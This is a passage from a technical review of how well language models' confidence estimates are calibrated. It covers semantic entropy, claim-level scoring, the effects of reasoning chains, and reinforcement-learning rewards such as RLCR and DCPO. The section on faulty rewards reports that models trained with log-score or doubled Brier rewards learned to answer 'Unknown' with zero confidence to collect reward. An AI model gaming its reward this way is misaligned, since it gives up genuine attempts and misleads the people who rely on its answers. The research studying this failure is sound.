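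These puzzles supply all the evidence and have exact solutions. Good results on them make it plausible that the best models can give usable contingent forecasts, but they don't show how well calibrated such forecasts are for real events.

### Ten samples and semantic entropy

Free-form answers raise the problem of wording again. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, deal with it by measuring how widely a model's answers vary in meaning. A researcher samples several answers to one question, and a second language model puts two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other. In the simpler version of the method, the share of samples in each cluster, *p_k*, then goes into the standard formula for entropy:

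$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

Suppose that ten answers about when a bridge opened include six that mean 1932, three that mean 1930 and one that means 1923. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln0.6+0.3\ln0.3+0.1\ln0.1)=0.90$$

The entropy over meanings would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they all differed. If the ten answers were all worded differently, the entropy over the exact strings would be 2.30 even though six of them mean the same thing.

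Unlike the share of the largest cluster, entropy depends on how the minority answers are spread. If the other four answers all meant 1930, the entropy would be 0.67, and if each gave a different year, it would be 1.23. The largest cluster would have 60% of the samples in both cases.

Semantic entropy can rank answers by how doubtful they are, which is discrimination, but converting a score such as 0.90 into a calibrated probability of being right takes a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Like other sampling methods, it also misses mistakes that the model makes every time.

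Researchers still use the method as a baseline. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared a new estimator with semantic entropy, ten-sample agreement and stated confidence on nine datasets, using four models that included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Averaged over the models, the new estimator had the best discrimination and the lowest calibration error on all nine datasets. It did not require fine-tuning.

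### Answers that make many claims

One confidence figure is not enough for a page that mixes true and false statements. Sánchez reports that in his own work, Claude Fable 5 gave him accurate tables of results along with three unsupported statements about how he had designed the study, all in the same tone.

The usual remedy is to score the text claim by claim. Farquhar and colleagues split a biography into individual factual claims. For each claim, a language model writes questions that the claim would answer, and the original model answers those questions several times. If the biography gives a chemist's birthplace as Lyon, but the repeated answers name five different cities, the claim gets a high entropy and is flagged for the reader.

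Even if a model's confidence in each claim is calibrated, that isn't enough to calculate the chance that a whole answer is right. An answer might make ten claims, each with a 90% chance of being right. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If they are all right or all wrong together, for example because the model may have confused two people with the same name, the chance is 90%.

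*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) lists confidence over interdependent claims as an open problem. Its results for Llama 3.1 8B also show that claim-level scoring does not always improve calibration. On TriviaQA, its method had an ECE of 0.200, compared with 0.046 for few-shot prompting, and AUROC was close to chance for both. On TruthfulQA, its method had an ECE of 0.506, compared with 0.386 for few-shot prompting, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.154.

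Band and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, score a text by what a reader can infer from it. A person or another language model reads the text and then gives probabilities for the possible answers to related questions. The text is calibrated if those probabilities match how often the answers are correct.

Suppose the model's information gives a 70% chance that the chemist was born in Lyon. If the model writes "she was probably born in Lyon, though I'm only about 70% sure", the reader forecasts 70%, with an expected Brier score of 0.21. If it states flatly that she was born in Lyon, the reader forecasts 100% and the expected score worsens to 0.30. If it leaves out her birthplace, the reader has no basis for a forecast, so this method can also penalise vagueness, which claim-by-claim scoring can't do because there is no claim to score.

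The method handles hedges in ordinary words and allows for claims of unequal importance. But the score depends on the reader and the questions. A reader who takes "probably" to mean 90% would make the same text look overconfident, and a reader who already knows the answer would make a bad text look good. Band and colleagues also used such scores as a reward in training.

### The cost of sampling

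Stating a confidence needs only a few extra tokens. Sampling needs compute in proportion to the number of samples, while the benefit levels off. Xiong and colleagues tried up to 13 samples and found that the later ones added little, and Tian and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement for GPT-3.5 from increasing 10 samples to 20.

Drawing ten samples takes little computation when an answer is a few words long, but far more with reasoning models and agents. In the study by Potash, DeepSeek V4-Pro wrote about 16,900 tokens of reasoning for each probability, so ten samples would take about 169,000. Sánchez paid about 63 cents per question when Fable 5 had to search the full set of documents, so ten attempts at a question would cost more than six dollars. Long texts require even more samples. Checking 20 claims with three questions each and ten samples per question takes 600 answers, which must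 then be clustered.

Combining stated and sampling-based confidence extracts more information from a small number of samples. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4 list several ranked guesses in each of five samples, then fitted one set of probabilities to all the rankings. This lowered average ECE from 0.120 with simple agreement to 0.069. Average AUROC rose only from 0.669 to 0.676, so the extra information improved calibration without making wrong answers much easier to identify.

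## Does reasoning before answering make confidence more reliable?

A chain of thought could make a model's confidence more reliable, because the model can learn how doubtful its answer is by comparing it with alternatives. It could also make the model's confidence less reliable, because a long argument for a wrong answer can make that answer look well supported. Studies since 2025 have reported both effects. They measure confidence in different ways, and some compare reasoning with little or no reasoning while others compare more reasoning with less.

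### Evidence that reasoning helps

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable results. It compares six open reasoning models, each with about 32 billion parameters, with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families. The questions came from two factual datasets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, and from maths and non-maths parts of two hard multiple-choice exams. Every model had to reason step by step, assess its confidence, and then choose one of ten bands, from "almost no chance" (0–10%) to "almost certain" (90–100%).

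Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model had better ECE, Brier score and AUROC than its non-reasoning counterpart in 33 of 36 comparisons. The correct count appears to be 32, because in their full tables another reasoning model had a slightly worse ECE on a maths set. The tables also give identical figures for two of the six models throughout, which looks like a copying error. Even allowing for both problems, the reasoning models did better in most comparisons.

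Higher accuracy doesn't explain all of the improvement in calibration. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 was right 72% of the time and R1-Distill-Qwen, a reasoning model built on it, 73%, yet expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.129 to 0.042. Qwen2.5 put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence bands, while R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range. But R1-Distill-Qwen still rarely gave a confidence below 50%, and on NonambigQA, where it was right only 49% of the time, its ECE was 0.195.

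The reasoning models' lead on LifeEval, described in the previous section, suggests the same conclusion, but Michael and colleagues prompted the chat models to reason step by step too.

### How a chain of thought could correct confidence

Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to "slow thinking", in which a model explores alternatives, checks its answer and backtracks. In one example, they asked R1-Distill-Qwen which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500, and interrupted its reasoning at each token to get an answer and a confidence. The answer was always Cleisthenes, which is correct. Confidence rose when the reasoning included the fact that he had created the council, fell when the model considered Pericles, and rose again when it ruled Pericles out. Confidence would presumably have stayed lower if the model had found no reason to rule Pericles out.

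Yoon and colleagues cut each chain of thought off after 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of its length and measured calibration across whole datasets at every cut. The reasoning models' calibration mostly improved steadily as more of the chain was kept. The non-reasoning models usually showed no clear trend, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best with no chain at all.

They then edited R1-Distill-Qwen's chains and had the model state its confidence again after reading the edited version:

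| Chain of thought | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the closing assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No chain | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

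Removing the alternatives and backtracking from the reasoning eliminated nearly all of the improvement in expected calibration error, while accuracy hardly changed. Explicit reasoning about confidence made little difference. Without the hedging phrases, the model became more overconfident but separated right answers from wrong ones better. On TriviaQA, it then almost always chose the 95% or 65% confidence band, and most of its answers in the 65% band were wrong.

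This experiment shows that stated confidence depends on what the chain contains. It is weaker evidence that exploring alternatives produces good calibration, because the edited chain argues for a single answer, which could raise confidence by itself. Yoon and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, where they gave ordinary models three examples of slow thinking in the prompt. Calibration improved for all three models they tried. GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 on TriviaQA and from 0.338 to 0.126 on NonambigQA. A model can therefore get much of the benefit without special training.

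Extending reasoning chains past the point where the models would have stopped helped less. When Yoon and colleagues added "Wait," to the end of a chain to make the model continue, calibration did not reliably improve.

### Evidence that more reasoning hurts

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 100 on five sets of questions, including school science, GPQA (a graduate-level science exam) and SimpleQA (hard factual questions). Their ratings were typically above 85, even for wrong answers. These models were therefore overconfident, but the study can't show whether reasoning was the cause because it included no ordinary models for comparison.

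In a second experiment, Mei and colleagues ran Claude and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning settings. On GPQA, going from low to high raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only a little and ECE rose by much more. A model can't work out an obscure date by thinking longer, so extra reasoning on such questions can make it more confident even though it knows no more than before.

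They also looked at questions that the models got wrong at every reasoning setting. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals average confidence. From the low to the high setting, it rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude, so longer reasoning made the models more confident in wrong answers. If confidence in right answers rose by more, though, wrong answers would have become easier for a supervisor to identify.

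Mei and colleagues gave a fresh copy of the model the original reasoning chain and asked it to look for flaws and state a new confidence, without changing the answer. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA, but made Claude more overconfident. The wording of the request also mattered, since a neutral request to reconsider slightly worsened average ECE.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, draw a stronger conclusion from a different task. They took 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors label many findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence, and asked models to supply the hidden labels. They did the same with 1,053 substances and other exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) has classified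 by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer.

Lacombe and colleagues varied Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning budget from zero to 24,576 tokens. On the climate statements, accuracy rose from 41.7% with no reasoning to 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. The early gain was only ten statements. On average, the model overstated the experts' confidence by 6% with no reasoning and by 21.3% with 384 tokens. On the cancer data, this overstatement grew from 15.6% with no reasoning to 35.6% with 320 tokens.

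Letting the model search the web had a far larger effect than any change in reasoning budget, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the climate statements from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to information limits performance more than reasoning does. But the IPCC reports are public, and the confidence label appears right after each statement, so a search that finds the original sentence also finds the answer. The 89.3% may therefore overstate how accurate the model would be with search on claims that no expert panel has rated.

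The study also measures something other than calibration as defined in the first section, because the model estimates how confident experts are in a claim rather than how likely its own answer is to be right. A model could be certain, and correct, that experts have low confidence in a finding. The results are evidence of a related problem, that longer reasoning can make a model overestimate how well established a claim is.

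In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) used prompts to vary how much a model reasoned before answering. Llama 3.1 8B answered 47 trick questions directly, after two or three sentences of reasoning, after a step-by-step solution, or after exploring several approaches, and then stated its confidence. They report an ECE of 0.044 for direct answers, 0.104 for brief reasoning, 0.050 for step-by-step solutions and 0.015 for the longest reasoning. They interpret this as partial support for their claim that a model can commit to an early guess and then grow more confident in it.

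The study's evidence is too weak to support much. Only 42% of responses were usable, and the model may have been more likely to give an unusable one when it was uncertain. The figures are also inconsistent. For direct answers, the paper reports an overall gap of 0.49 between average confidence and accuracy, but an ECE of 0.044. ECE can't be smaller than the overall gap, because gaps in individual bins can cancel in the overall figure but not in ECE. If the overall gaps are right, overconfidence fell by about half, to 0.25, with the longest reasoning, which would count against the paper's thesis.

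### Why a finished chain makes its conclusion look certain

All four of these studies used what the model wrote about confidence. Token probabilities behave differently, for a reason that follows from how a model generates text. Let *x* be the question, *r* a possible chain of thought and *a* an answer. The model's overall probability of giving answer *a* is

$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,r)$$

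Suppose that 60% of the reasoning chains a model might write for a maths problem end in 42 and the other 40% end in 45. Once the model has written "so the total is 45", the probability that it gives 45 as its final answer is perhaps 99%. The probability of 42 would be just as high after a chain that ended in 42. The final answer's probability therefore leaves out the uncertainty about which chain the model would write, *P*(*r* | *x*). It measures only whether the answer follows from the chain, so it can be high even when both are wrong.

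Measuring agreement among samples avoids the problem, because each sample gets a new chain. About six in ten samples will reach 42, which recovers the 60%. Multiplying the answer's probability by the probabilities of the chain's tokens would not help, since that product mostly reflects the chain's length and wording.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested this on models that answer questions about images. They ran four models with and without a chain of thought on four datasets and compared three kinds of confidence on each: the probability of the answer's tokens, agreement among ten samples, and the probability of "yes" when the model was asked whether its answer was right, which is close to P(True). The table shows how many of the four models had a lower ECE with reasoning.

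| Dataset | Answer's token probability | Probability of "yes" | Agreement among ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (naming breeds) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert-level problems) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| MathVista (visual maths) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total out of 16 | 3 | 10 | 16 |

The same reasoning chains worsened the calibration of token probabilities in 13 of 16 comparisons but improved the calibration of agreement in all 16. On MathVista, for example, InternVL3-9B's ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.200 when confidence was measured by token probability, and fell from 0.179 to 0.125 when it was measured by agreement.

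Discrimination changed in a similar way. Welch and colleagues measured it on a scale where 1 means every right answer is ranked above every wrong one and 0 is no better than chance. On MathVista, Qwen3-VL-8B's token probabilities scored 0.432 without reasoning and 0.219 with it. The token probabilities of a version trained to reason scored 0.011, barely better than chance, although that version was much more accurate. Agreement among its samples scored 0.767.

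Further results support the explanation. Longer chains had lower confidence, so length can't be what inflates token probabilities. But confidence rose with the number of times the final answer appeared in the chain, even among wrong answers. Welch and colleagues also blanked out every mention of the answer in Qwen3-VL-8B's chains on OK-VQA and recalculated the probability of the same answer. The discrimination score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The results were harder to interpret on MathVista, where blanking out random tokens did considerable damage, probably because a solution with missing numbers no longer makes sense.

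Agreement is not always the best choice. With reasoning, it had a lower ECE than token probabilities without reasoning in only 8 of the 16 comparisons. For simple visual questions, a model that answers at once may be a better source of confidence estimates when compute is limited. On MMMU-Pro-Vision, agreement after reasoning still had an ECE of at least 0.28 for every model.

Text-only models show the same weakness. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, had seven open models reason about multiple-choice questions, added "So, the answer is" after the reasoning, and measured the probability of each option. All seven were overconfident, with ECE between 0.191 and 0.415. AUROC was between 0.502 and 0.604, close to chance, as the explanation above predicts. The study didn't test the models without reasoning, so it can't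 show how much the reasoning contributed to these results.

Ozaki and colleagues also found that "maybe" and "perhaps" in the chains were associated with higher confidence, and phrases about checking for mistakes with lower confidence. This complicates the idea that a model lowers its confidence when its chain expresses doubt, though Ozaki and colleagues measured token probabilities and Yoon and colleagues studied stated confidence. Telling the models to avoid five of the phrases associated with higher confidence lowered ECE in six of the seven. But telling them to use those phrases lowered it in five, so the extra instruction may have mattered more than the phrases.

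### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

A system could also use confidence before a model has finished, either at the start to send hard problems to a stronger model or partway through to abandon an unpromising chain of reasoning. These uses need different information. *CALIBER* distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which concerns whether the model can solve the question, from confidence afterwards, which concerns whether this particular answer is right. If a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, its ideal confidence beforehand is 60%. Afterwards, it is close to 100% for the six correct attempts and close to 0% for the other four.

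Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, studied how training affects each stage. They started from one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and trained three copies on the same collection of maths problems:

- Supervised fine-tuning taught one copy to imitate correct solutions by a larger reasoning model.
- RLVR had another copy write its own solutions and rewarded correct final answers.
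- On-policy distillation had the third copy write its own solutions while the larger model supplied target probabilities for every token.

Their confidence measure comes from the *k* most likely candidates for the next token:

$$c=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v\in \text{top }k}\ln p(v)$$

The score is high when one candidate has most of the probability. With *k* = 2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 0.69, while 0.98 and 0.02 give 1.97. Since the score isn't a probability, the study can test discrimination but not calibration in the strict sense.

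Li and colleagues measured confidence before reasoning as the score of the first token, and tested whether this score was higher on problems that the model went on to solve by majority vote. They measured confidence after reasoning as the average score over each finished chain, then took a majority vote among the 10% of chains with the highest averages. The table gives averages over four maths benchmarks.

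| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote among all chains | Accuracy, vote among the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| RLVR | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After RLVR, the model's confidence before reasoning predicted correctness worse than chance on all four benchmarks, as it tended to be more confident on problems it would fail. Yet the RLVR model was the only one of the four models whose confidence in finished reasoning chains clearly helped to select answers. Filtering by this confidence raised its accuracy by 5.4 percentage points but lowered accuracy by about five points for the other two trained models.

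An AUROC of 0.32 still carries information, since anyone who knew the ranking was reversed could flip it and get 0.68, better than the distilled model. But the first token of a solution is often a stock opening, so its probability may reflect how predictable that opening is rather than how hard the problem is. RLVR rewards only final answers, so nothing in the training ties the first token's probabilities to difficulty. Asking the model directly for its chance of success might give a different result.

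Confidence measured during reasoning gave the clearest signal in the model trained by supervised fine-tuning. Li and colleagues stopped a chain of reasoning when its average confidence over a recent stretch fell below a threshold, and left that chain out of the results. When this cut the number of tokens to 30% of the original, the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US maths competition, rose from 18.8% to 26.9%. The accuracy of the model trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rose from 21.6% to 25.1% at half the tokens, but was 22.9% at 30%.

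The way confidence changed along the chain helps explain these differences. In the fine-tuned model, correct chains had somewhat higher confidence than wrong ones almost throughout. In the RLVR model, the two were indistinguishable at first and separated once the model had settled on an approach. In the distilled model, correct chains started with higher confidence, but wrong ones overtook them by the later part of the chain. Measuring confidence over only the last 40% of each chain, and voting among the most confident 5%, raised the RLVR model's gain over a plain vote to 6.1 points. Measuring it over only the first 60% helped the distilled model, but a plain vote was still better.

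The 5.4-point gain calls for caution because it comes mostly from the 2025 AIME, where accuracy rose from 29.3% to 40.7%, and each AIME set has only 30 problems. One of the other three benchmarks showed no gain. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* builds on the DeepConf filtering method, and *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) found that much of what such filtering detects is chain length. Shorter chains are more often correct, so a filter that favours them can raise accuracy even if confidence adds little information beyond length. A confidence filter should therefore have to outperform one that keeps the shortest chains, since length requires no extra computation to measure.

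Li and colleagues' result is compatible with the finding that reasoning makes token probabilities unreliable, because the two studies used different measures. Welch and colleagues scored only the tokens of the final answer, which corresponds to *P*(*a* | *x*, *r*) in the formula above. Li and colleagues averaged over the whole chain, including the steps at which the model was still choosing between approaches, so their measure retains some information about *r*.

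### How far the studies agree

Much of the conflict between studies comes from their choice of confidence signal, and even stated confidence depends on how the question is asked. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a plain number instead of one of ten bands, three of the four reasoning models had a higher ECE on NonambigQA than their non-reasoning counterparts. The difference was tiny for two of them, but GLM-Z1's ECE was 0.306, compared with 0.217 for its counterpart. AUROC was still better for all four reasoning models. Mei and colleagues also asked for numbers, which may be one reason their models looked worse. Yoon's results suggest that reasoning improves discrimination more dependably than ECE, and that the advantage in ECE depends partly on giving the model a good scale.

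The studies also make different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues mainly compared slow thinking with ordinary step-by-step answers, while Mei and colleagues and Lacombe and colleagues mostly compared longer reasoning with shorter. Both sets of results can be true if the first stretch of reasoning brings most of the benefit. This explanation fits the findings that "Wait," did not improve calibration and that accuracy on the climate statements peaked early.

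Accuracy and difficulty explain another part, since an overconfident model's ECE improves whenever its accuracy rises and its confidence stays the same. This fits Mei and colleagues' finding that calibration improved on GPQA but not on SimpleQA. Similarly, in the vision-language study, the calibration of the probability of "yes" improved for all four models on the two sets that demand reasoning and worsened for all four on OK-VQA, where a chain of thought lowered every model's accuracy.

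Studies disagree on whether reasoning makes confidence more reliable on factual questions. In one study, reasoning improved the calibration of stated confidence on TriviaQA and NonambigQA, but in another, longer reasoning worsened it on SimpleQA. SimpleQA is harder, and the studies also used different models and response scales. No study has varied these factors one at a time. Results also conflict when confidence is measured by agreement among sampled answers. Welch and colleagues found that reasoning improved calibration by this measure in all 16 vision-language comparisons, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues found that a chain of thought made base models underconfident. Welch and colleagues tested only tuned models, which tend to start out overconfident. If reasoning raises accuracy faster than agreement, it would bring such models closer to calibration but make a calibrated base model underconfident.

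## Can reinforcement learning reward calibrated confidence?

Plain RLVR rewards only correct final answers. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on maths problems, using GRPO. This method samples a group of solutions to each problem (here, eight) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

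The two error figures match the paper's averages for token-probability confidence over five maths benchmarks, where ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. The paper defines overconfidence error as one part of ECE, so it can't be larger than ECE, and the calculation must have used some other weighting. The fall in ECE doesn't show that confidence became better calibrated, because accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, which lowers an overconfident model's ECE even if its confidence stays the same. Discrimination got worse, with AUROC falling from 0.796 to 0.749 for token probabilities and from 0.609 to 0.532, close to chance, for stated confidence.

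Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) provide cleaner evidence in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, because accuracy hardly changed in their test. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR on one question-answering dataset and tested it on six others. Accuracy went from 53.3% to 53.9%, while the ECE of stated confidence rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

The reason is the same as for preference tuning: when only correctness earns a reward, the model can maximize its expected reward by putting all its probability on the answer most likely to be right. Ma and colleagues conclude that training without a term to preserve variety ends with a single correct solution. Their proof supports a slightly weaker claim, since any mixture of correct solutions earns the same reward. But the reward doesn't prevent the model from collapsing to one solution, and a model that has learned to be this certain can be just as certain of a wrong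 answer to a new problem.

The reward also ignores the number that the model states as its confidence.

### Adding a Brier score to the reward

The main remedy, which Damani and colleagues call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), makes the number count. The model reasons, answers, writes a short analysis of its uncertainty and states a confidence *q*. With *z* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

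$$R=z-(q-z)^2$$

A right answer earns 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.75 at 50%. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% and 0.25 at 50%.

If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is *p* minus the expected Brier score from the first section:

$$p-\bigl[(q-p)^2+p(1-p)\bigr]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, *q*, equals the probability that the answer is right, *p*. The expected reward is then *p*², which increases with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average, and one with a 40% chance earns 0.16.

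The same reward can be understood as an exam that deducts marks for wrong answers, a connection that Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove for a whole family of rewards. Suppose an exam gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a blank and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. Answering pays only if the chance of being right is above *t*. Now suppose that *t* varies between exams with density 2(1 − *t*), and that the model answers whenever its stated confidence is above *t*. Its average mark for a right answer is

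$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt=1-(1-q)^2$$

which is the RLCR reward, and the same calculation gives −*q*² for a wrong answer. Because the model has to state its confidence without knowing the threshold, it does best to report the true figure.

### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

Other proper scoring rules can fail in this role. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, the best expected reward for an answer with probability *p* is

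$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)=p-H(p)$$

where *H* is the entropy. At *p* = 0.5 this is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, and as *p* approaches 0 it approaches 0. A model therefore earns more by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong, with almost no confidence, than by making an honest attempt with an even chance. Attempting the question pays only when *p* is above about 0.65.

The log score fails because its penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. Damani and colleagues show that their theorem extends to bounded proper scoring rules, but the weight on the rule also matters. Doubling the Brier term changes the best expected reward to *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative for any *p* between 0 and 0.5. With the Brier score alone, the best expected reward is −*p*(1 − *p*), so a deliberate mistake with zero confidence earns the maximum reward of 0.

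Tan and colleagues tested whether models learn to exploit these faults. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with each reward on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied paragraphs, and on DeepMath, which contains hard maths problems. The table shows accuracy by question difficulty.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
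| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the two faulty mixtures, HotpotQA accuracy fell by the largest proportion on the hard questions, where a genuine attempt was least likely to be rewarded. Some models learned to answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The log score lowered accuracy much less on an easier maths set, from 75.5% to 69.8% on medium questions.

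However, a sound reward doesn't guarantee good training. A reward of *q* for a right answer and *q* + ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one is also highest, on average, when the model tries to answer correctly and reports its true confidence, yet a model trained with it reached only 33.1% accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems. This reward penalises overconfidence more than an equal amount of underconfidence. That bias might be useful for monitoring if missing a mistake is worse than making an unnecessary check, and models trained with rewards of this type tended to be less overconfident.

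### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed to answer each question, so that the training data would include questions the model couldn't reliably answer. They compared RLCR with several ways of getting confidence from a model trained by plain RLVR. The method that used the most compute was a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right. The last three columns of the table show averages over six datasets that were not used in training.

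| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, answer's token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLVR with classifier (log loss) | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
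| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR removed nearly all the calibration error but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. It also did best on the other datasets, though its ECE of 0.21 there is still too high for a supervisor to trust its stated confidence as it is.

RLCR's advantage was smaller in a separate run on 15,000 maths problems. It cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, but the classifier did equally well on ECE and had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). Training the model first on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1 raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78. This extra training also lowered accuracy on non-maths questions from 50.9% to 43.8%, possibly because it erased some of what the model had learned.

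Changing the reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Asking the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. When told to skip the analysis, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 and used 113 tokens per answer instead of 249.

Another test of RLCR sampled several answers to each question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. Since only one answer can be right, the total shouldn't exceed 100%. The RLCR model's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but higher on unfamiliar datasets, so it could still be confident in two answers that contradict each other.

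### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues argue that combining correctness and calibration in one reward sacrifices accuracy. Their alternative, decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO), splits each response into a reasoning part, which includes the answer, and a confidence part. It rewards the reasoning tokens only for correctness and the confidence tokens only for being close to a target. The target is the average of the share of the group's eight solutions that were right and the solution's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If six of the eight are right, the target is 0.875 for a right solution and 0.375 for a wrong one.

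Over the five maths benchmarks, DCPO cut the ECE of Qwen3-8B's stated confidence from 0.435 before training to 0.128. Its accuracy was 60.8%, similar to plain GRPO's 60.4% and higher than RLCR's 56.5%. RLCR's ECE was 0.139, though, so most of the improvement in calibration didn't depend on separating the rewards. The main benefit of separating them was higher accuracy. In an ablation that supports this, removing the separation from DCPO lowered accuracy to 57.3% and raised ECE to 0.258.

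The size of RLCR's accuracy loss depends on whether the GRPO model also has to state its confidence, which it was not trained to do. When it had to, its accuracy was 57.4%, only 0.9 points above RLCR's. In this comparison, RLCR was more accurate on three of the five benchmarks and less accurate only on the two sets of AIME competition problems.

### The gradient conflict

Ma and colleagues offer a proof that improving accuracy conflicts with improving calibration when a model is overconfident. They assign a confidence φ(*y*) to each solution and define the model's confidence on a problem as the average of φ over the solutions it might write. They assume that correct solutions tend to have higher φ. Shifting probability toward correct solutions then raises average confidence, which is already too high.

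A model might solve a problem either carefully or hastily. When it is careful, it states 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time. When it is hasty, it states 70% confidence and is right 20% of the time. If it does each half the time, its average confidence is 80% and its accuracy is 40%. If the two confidence levels are fixed, it can lower its average confidence only by being hasty more often, which makes it less accurate.

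The proof depends on φ staying fixed, but RLCR trains the confidence the model states. The model can keep its careful solutions and learn to state 60% confidence after them.

The proof also leaves out part of the calibration gradient. Calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy, but the proof counts only the change in confidence and treats accuracy as a constant target. In the example, being careful every time narrows the gap from 40 points to 30, and being hasty every time widens it to 50. Accuracy and calibration therefore improve together. The same holds in general for a squared gap. Write *C* for average confidence, *A* for accuracy, and φ₊ and φ₋ for the average confidence of right and wrong solutions. With the missing part restored, the inner product of the two gradients under the proof's metric is

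$$2(C-A)\,A(1-A)\,\bigl(1-(\varphi_{+}-\varphi_{-})\bigr)$$

which can't be negative when the model is overconfident, because φ₊ − φ₋ is at most 1.

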